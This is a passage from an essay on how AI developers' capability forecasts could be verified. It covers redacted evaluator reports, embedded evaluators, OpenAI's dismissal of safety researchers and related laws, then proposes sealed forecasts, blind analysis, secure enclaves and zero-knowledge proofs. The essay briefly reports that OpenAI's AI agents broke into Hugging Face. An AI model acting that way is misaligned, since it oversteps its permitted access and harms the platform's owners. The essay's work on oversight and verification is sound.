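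Mowshowitz points out that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Someone who suspects that a shortage of processors will soon slow the company down can't find out whether METR considered this properly. The remaining evidence may also be unrepresentative, even if nobody chose it to mislead. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it could publish. This may be true, but readers can't check it.

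Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but says they should have to rely as little as possible on the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's earlier report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came fairly close to this standard by Cotra's account, although METR did not publish the prompts or code it had used. The November report fell well short of it.

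METR had met fewer obstacles that spring. In a pilot study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR probably met fewer obstacles because the pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might cause harm, whereas the November assessment was about how Anthropic was improving its models so quickly, which a competitor would pay well to know.

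A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a document instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February Risk Report contained no specific redactions, but it relied substantially on evidence that was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. In its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report.

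Anthropic has acknowledged the problem in another case. When its Mythos Preview model was much more capable than the earlier trend suggested, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. This distinction matters because an AI system that could have made the advance might soon make others. Anthropic's most direct evidence was interviews with the people who had made the advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information.

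No one can be sure of repeating the work later, either. A Greenwich team could reanalyse the Sobral plates in 1979 because the observatory had kept them for almost sixty years. To repeat METR's assessment in 2040, a researcher would need the unredacted report, the internal scores, the interview notes and perhaps the models themselves. Anthropic controls most of these. If it deletes them, or loses the software that can read them, nobody will be able to settle a dispute about what they meant.

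### Who may publish what

In October 2026, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and likened them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

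It is still unclear how narrow the redactions will be. The November report, which appeared three weeks after the announcement, was missing most of its best evidence, but it was written under terms that let Anthropic remove anything non-public. The first report under the new arrangement will be a better guide.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says these teams used their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

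Delaying publication is especially damaging for a forecast. If an assessor sees a forecast in March and can publish it only in September, after the result is known, there is no public record of the forecast from before the result. The public has to take the assessor's word that the figure did not change.

The blogger SE Gyges thinks such arrangements are worse than inadequate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's test of independence covers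 equity and financial or operational dependence, so it would not rule out a friendship.

I think the point about authority is stronger. Dyson and Eddington were close friends, but this did little harm because other astronomers could repeat the calculation and photograph other eclipses. Friendship is a more serious concern when only the friends have seen the data. But even an evaluator with no ties to the company would have to leave if it withdrew access, while Einstein could not have stopped the astronomers from observing the eclipse.

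### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

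The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

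ABC News notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have applied a vague one to people it found inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the evidence they would need is confidential.

Whatever the truth, the effect on evaluators could be the same. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than the rules allow, and an evaluator who interviews them cannot correct for what they leave out. The three researchers fear that the way people talked about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, has already discouraged open disagreement. The Greenwich staff who measured the Sobral plates did not face this risk from Einstein, who had no power to dismiss them.

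### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on forecasts. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must then sort the most serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but companies must justify it and state their assumptions.

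Those are close to the conditions that made Einstein's prediction checkable, but fewer people can read the estimate. The company gives its full safety framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risk. It can remove commercially sensitive material from the summary. Officials could therefore score these forecasts as the dates pass, but the public mostly could not. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified one and found none.

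California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require forecasts or outside audits. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but California exempts those summaries from its public records law. The act protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

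California's SB 53 addresses the loss of evidence. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents the act requires, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the removed material for five years. Under a similar five-year rule, Greenwich could have thrown away the Sobral plates in the 1920s. The duty to keep material also doesn't cover the data behind an evaluator's report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days.

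AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic notes that they pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. An auditor who checks that a company follows its own procedures might never check whether the company's forecasts came true. Cotra doubts that auditing can achieve much yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

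### Whether the secrets are worth keeping

No government or company could have used the Sobral star positions to do harm, but an AI developer's training records could be used that way, and Anthropic has a serious argument for withholding them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for the full METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, but people who think AI is advancing too fast also have a safety reason to hesitate before giving every laboratory the methods of one of the fastest developers.

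Attackers might also use the information, and every outsider who holds it is another target. METR (2026) reported that thieves stole a key to public AI models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

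Confidentiality may also be why companies give evaluators access. A company that expected its training methods to appear in a public report would show evaluators much less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in November but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. The alternative might have been another index of public test scores, with no interviews or internal data.

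The weakness of this defence is that the company decides what counts as too sensitive, and its view can change quickly. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026, the date of White's letter. This suggests that Anthropic can find ways to disclose information when it sees an advantage in doing so. It doesn't prove that the redacted evidence was harmless to disclose, and a loss curve probably reveals less than a description of how the company trains its models.

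Cotra argues more broadly for openness, because companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain little from haste, also need evidence to contribute to safety standards. Publication exposes poor evaluators too. If evaluators had to publish only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

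These benefits are easiest to obtain for methods of monitoring and controlling AI, because a developer can describe them without explaining how to build a stronger model. The evidence in the November report was harder to share. A measurement of how much AI speeds up each kind of research at Anthropic would help the public judge the danger, but it would also show a competitor where to invest. There are safety arguments for both openness and secrecy, and I don't see how publishing or withholding the whole file could satisfy both.

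White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted the case against publication but argued that it did not justify refusing a confidential copy to a parliamentary committee, and asked for one by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

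In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would address the objection that an evaluator's access lasts only as long as the company allows it. Confidential disclosure of either kind would also let a second group review METR's conclusions, consult its own experts and disagree. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would have the committee's word as well as METR's. That is stronger evidence than one organisation's word, but weaker than the page of star positions that Russell had.

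## How a developer's prediction could be tested without publishing its secrets

Henry Norris Russell could recalculate the eclipse result because the astronomers had published the star positions. AI developers are unlikely to publish the equivalent, but they could still let outsiders test a forecast while keeping the model, the method and most of the data secret. The tools for this exist, although people have mostly tried them separately and for other purposes.

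Suppose a company is about to train a large model. It predicts that the base model will have a pretraining loss of 0.80, while the trend of its earlier models points to 0.86. It doesn't mind if outsiders eventually learn these numbers, but it won't explain how it makes its forecasts or hand over the model. A group of outside referees runs the test.

### Agreeing on what the number means

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a prediction as connecting things known beforehand to a measurable outcome. In one of its examples, a company planning its next large model predicts the model's performance from the computing power, the amount of text and the number of parameters.

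For a loss forecast, the company and the referees must also agree on the test text, how to split it into tokens, and the stage of training at which to measure the loss. They also need a deadline and a computing budget, because a company without either could keep training until the loss reached 0.80.

The safest test text is one that nobody has written yet. The referees could register a rule for collecting it, such as "all code added to these fifty public projects in the week after training ends". The model could not have memorised the text, and nobody would have to keep it secret. But the company's forecast would be less certain, because it would have to predict the loss on text it had never seen. The referees could instead use a private text, but they would have to keep it secret from the company.

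The computing budget is the hardest condition to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove facts about a model's training without revealing the model. A proof on a 512-token challenge took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. Large training runs cover trillions of tokens, so for now the referees would have to rely on the company's own records of its computing use.

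### Sealing the prediction

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string as the first.

The company writes its forecast in a file and publishes only the file's hash. After the measurement it publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash. If the result matches the published hash, the company must have written the forecast before it published the hash. Robert Hooke did much the same in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. He gave the solution two years later.

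The file also has to contain a long random number. Without it, a competitor could hash "loss 0.00", "loss 0.01" and so on until one matched the published hash, since there are only 101 two-decimal values from 0 to 1.

A seal would also help evaluators whose contracts let a company delay their reports. If the contract allowed it, they could publish the hash of a forecast as soon as they saw the forecast, and publish the forecast itself later.

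But a hash proves only a forecast's date. The company could seal 21 files, one for each hundredth from 0.70 to 0.90, wait for the result and open only the one that matched. That file would have a genuine date, but it wouldn't show that the company could predict the result. Companies have made similar selections with benchmark scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best.

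A public register of all seals would make this trick visible. Each entry would give the hash, the model, the quantity and the deadline, and only one entry would be allowed for each quantity. The company would also give the referees a copy of the file, so it could not refuse to open a seal after a bad result. The company could still keep private seals elsewhere, but readers would give it no credit for them.

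The register can't stop a company from entering only its easiest forecasts. A forecast that next year's loss will be lower than this year's is almost certain to come true, so its success would be weak evidence of the company's understanding. The referees therefore need a rival value to compare with the forecast.

### Which results would count

The referees, rather than the company, should choose how to calculate the trend that the prediction has to beat, because a company would be tempted to choose the one that was easier to beat. For example, starting from a loss of 0.76, the rate of improvement in OpenAI's published losses before February 2026 gives 0.75 after six months, while the rate since then gives 0.68.

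In the invented case, the prediction and the trend differ by 0.06. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01, the separation is 6 standard deviations, somewhat better than with the best telescope in 1919. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the separation is 2 standard deviations, about the same as Eddington's on Principe.

Before the measurement, the referees register a rule for the verdict:

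- The result counts for the company if it is within two standard deviations of 0.80 and at least three from 0.86.
- It counts against the company if it is more than three standard deviations from 0.80.
- Any other result counts for neither side.

| Measured loss | Verdict with an error of 0.01 | Verdict with an error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Against | For |
| 0.80 | For | Neither |
| 0.83 | Neither | Neither |
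| 0.86 | Against | Neither |
| 0.90 | Against | Against |

With the smaller error, the test works well. The company gets a favourable verdict about 95 per cent of the time if the model's true loss is 0.80, but only about once in 30,000 tests if it is 0.86.

With the larger error, the verdict is "neither" about 85 per cent of the time, whichever value is right. Even a measurement of exactly 0.80 would not count in the company's favour, because it is only two standard deviations from the trend. The referees can work this out before they start, and should then improve the measurement or call off the test. Using nine times as much text would reduce the error from 0.03 to 0.01 if errors in different passages are independent.

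In the first row of the table, a loss of 0.75 is better than the 0.80 the company predicted, but with an error of 0.01 it is still a clear miss. The company would have built a stronger model than it expected, which is more worrying for safety than building a weaker one. With an error of 0.03, the same reading is compatible with 0.80 but not with 0.86, so it supports the company's prediction.

The referees also have to include the company's own uncertainty. If the company forecasts 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the referees' measurement error is 0.01, the combined error is √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022, and the separation falls from 6 to 2.7. A vague forecast is therefore harder to refute but also less likely to succeed clearly. The referees should allow for the trend's uncertainty in the same way.

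### Bad data and hidden answers

The referees also have to decide in advance which data to exclude. They might drop any passage that shares a run of fifty words with the training data. A study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Only the company has access to its training data, so the referees would have to supervise the search or run it themselves on the company's computers.

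A forecast can miss because the training run went wrong, for example if chips fail or engineers find a mistake halfway through and change the settings. The company should be able to declare such a run void, but it can see the loss during training and could use this right to escape a forecast that was about to fail. The rules should list the faults that qualify and require the company to produce its logs. Void entries should stay in the register so that readers can see if one company has an unusual number of them.

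No list will cover every fault. When an unlisted one occurs, the referees can publish the result both with and without the doubtful data, as Dyson did for the Sobral astrographic telescope.

They can also make the choice without knowing which side it helps. In a blind analysis, someone outside the analysis team adds a secret number to every measured loss. If the secret number is 0.04 and the real result is 0.81, the analysts see 0.85 and cannot tell whether the model is close to the company's prediction or to the trend. They can still see how much the losses vary between passages, because every loss has shifted by the same amount. They decide what to exclude and how to calculate the error, register the method, and only then learn the secret number.

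This works only if the analysts have no other way to learn the answer. They must not see the model's raw probabilities, which would let them calculate the loss directly, or talk to engineers who watched the training run. The company's own staff can never be blind in this sense, which is one reason to give the analysis to outsiders.

Two teams should do the analysis separately, and each should seal its answer before seeing the other's. Eddington went back to his own measurements after hearing the first figure from Sobral, and a sealed answer would have shown what he had concluded beforehand. If the two answers differ by more than an agreed amount, perhaps 0.005, the referees should give no verdict until they know why. Comparing the answers can reveal a mistake in the calculation or an eccentric judgement. Because it would miss a fault in data that both teams received from the company, the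 referees also need a way to run the model themselves.

### A private model on a private text

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer, built into its chips, that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the chip produces a signed hash of the software the enclave is running. The company and the referees each compare this with the hash of the agreed program. If the hashes match, the company sends in the model and the referees send in the text. The program calculates the loss, releases that one number and deletes the rest.

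The protection holds only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against the users, and the software contains no way to send out the data. The second condition is hard to check when the developer's code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer black out the sensitive parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send anything out.

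The first trial, in 2024, was more of a rehearsal. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The nonprofit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 in place of a secret one and five rows of a public biology data set in place of secret questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computing. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect anything confidential.

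In a 2026 pilot, AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

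The technical paper on the pilot is more cautious. Removing all of Google's own methods from the code would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what it was running. AVERI therefore relied on Google in several places to keep AVERI's prompts secret from Google. If the forecast is Google's, the referees should insist on another company's cloud.

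The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, so the paper proposes linking enclaves into a cluster next. Chips lose less than 5 per cent of their speed when running in an enclave, and the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code reviews. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and intends to use the results in voluntary standards for measuring AI systems.

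An enclave does not show that the company has loaded the right model. The company could train three models and load the one whose loss was closest to 0.80. To prevent this, the company would have to register a hash of the model's weights as soon as training ended, along with the records of that run, and the enclave would check that the loaded weights matched the hash.

### Proof without a special chip

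With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince outsiders that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this to test scores. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, a score and a proof that a model with that hash earned the score. A customer who later suspects that the developer has switched models can demand a proof that an answer came from the same weights. The method worked only on small models and revealed their general design. It also left the developer free to choose a flattering test, a problem that the referees' register would solve.

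Proofs that a response came from a particular model are no longer limited to small models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which produces such proofs, and suggested that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model ordinarily takes to read the same text.

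That would be a burden for a chatbot but not for a one-time test. At 111 tokens a second, a million tokens of test text would take two and a half hours. But engineers would have to adapt FlashProve, because by default it proves only that one token was the model's first choice after a passage, while the loss depends on the probability the model gives every token in the text.

Another difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable prove the calculations of a slightly worse copy of the model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies slightly between machines, so the copy uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of encyclopedia text, Sable's copy of one model had a perplexity 8.3 per cent higher than the original's. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the copy's loss was about 0.08 higher.

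That is more than the 0.06 gap between the invented company's prediction and the trend. If the original model had a loss of exactly 0.80, a copy worse by the same amount would have a loss of 0.88, and the referees would reject a correct forecast. The company could avoid this by forecasting the copy's loss instead. Sable makes its copies with a fixed program, which the company could register along with the forecast.

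Song's system avoids the copy by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation. But under the system's default settings, a company could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and they are much too loose to test a difference of 0.06. For now, an enclave is probably more practical for a loss test, because it runs the original model at almost full speed.

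### Publishing the verdict, whatever it is

Before either knows the result, the company and the referees should commit to publishing it. The published record would contain the opened forecast, the measured loss and its error, the exclusions and the verdict. The weights, the training method and any private test text could stay secret. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for benchmarks, in which secure hardware signs the results and the parties post them to a public registry. Its prototype tested Meta's Llama 3.1.

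Psychology offers some evidence that such a commitment matters. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

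Chance cannot explain a gap of 52 percentage points in samples of this size. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports may reduce the selective publication of successes, the number of false positives, or both. But nobody assigned the studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat a disputed experiment, and such studies would fail more often in any format. The format also combines registration in advance with a promise to publish, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format worked as intended, and set out to pair each Registered Report with a closely matching ordinary paper.

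The promise to publish seems the more important part for AI developers. Campbell never published Lick's 1918 result, although other astronomers knew about the plates. A company that disliked how a test was going might likewise withdraw the referees' access before they finished. The referees could not force it to continue, but readers of the register could see that the deadline had passed without a verdict and which company had stopped the test.

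### Keeping the evidence

To measure the loss again in thirty years, a researcher would need the model's weights, the test text, the software that splits it into tokens and the program that ran in the enclave. The referees should publish a hash of each file with the verdict, so that a later team can confirm it has the originals. Storage would cost little, because a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

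Keeping the files secure is harder, because a valuable model is worth stealing. The company could encrypt the weights and split the key with the referees, so that neither could open the file alone. But the company may close, and encryption that is safe today may not be in thirty years. The referees might agree to destroy the weights once they judged the risk of theft too high, and keep the model's probability for each token of the test text. A later team could repeat the analysis from those probabilities, as the Greenwich team did with the Sobral plates, but it could not run the model again.
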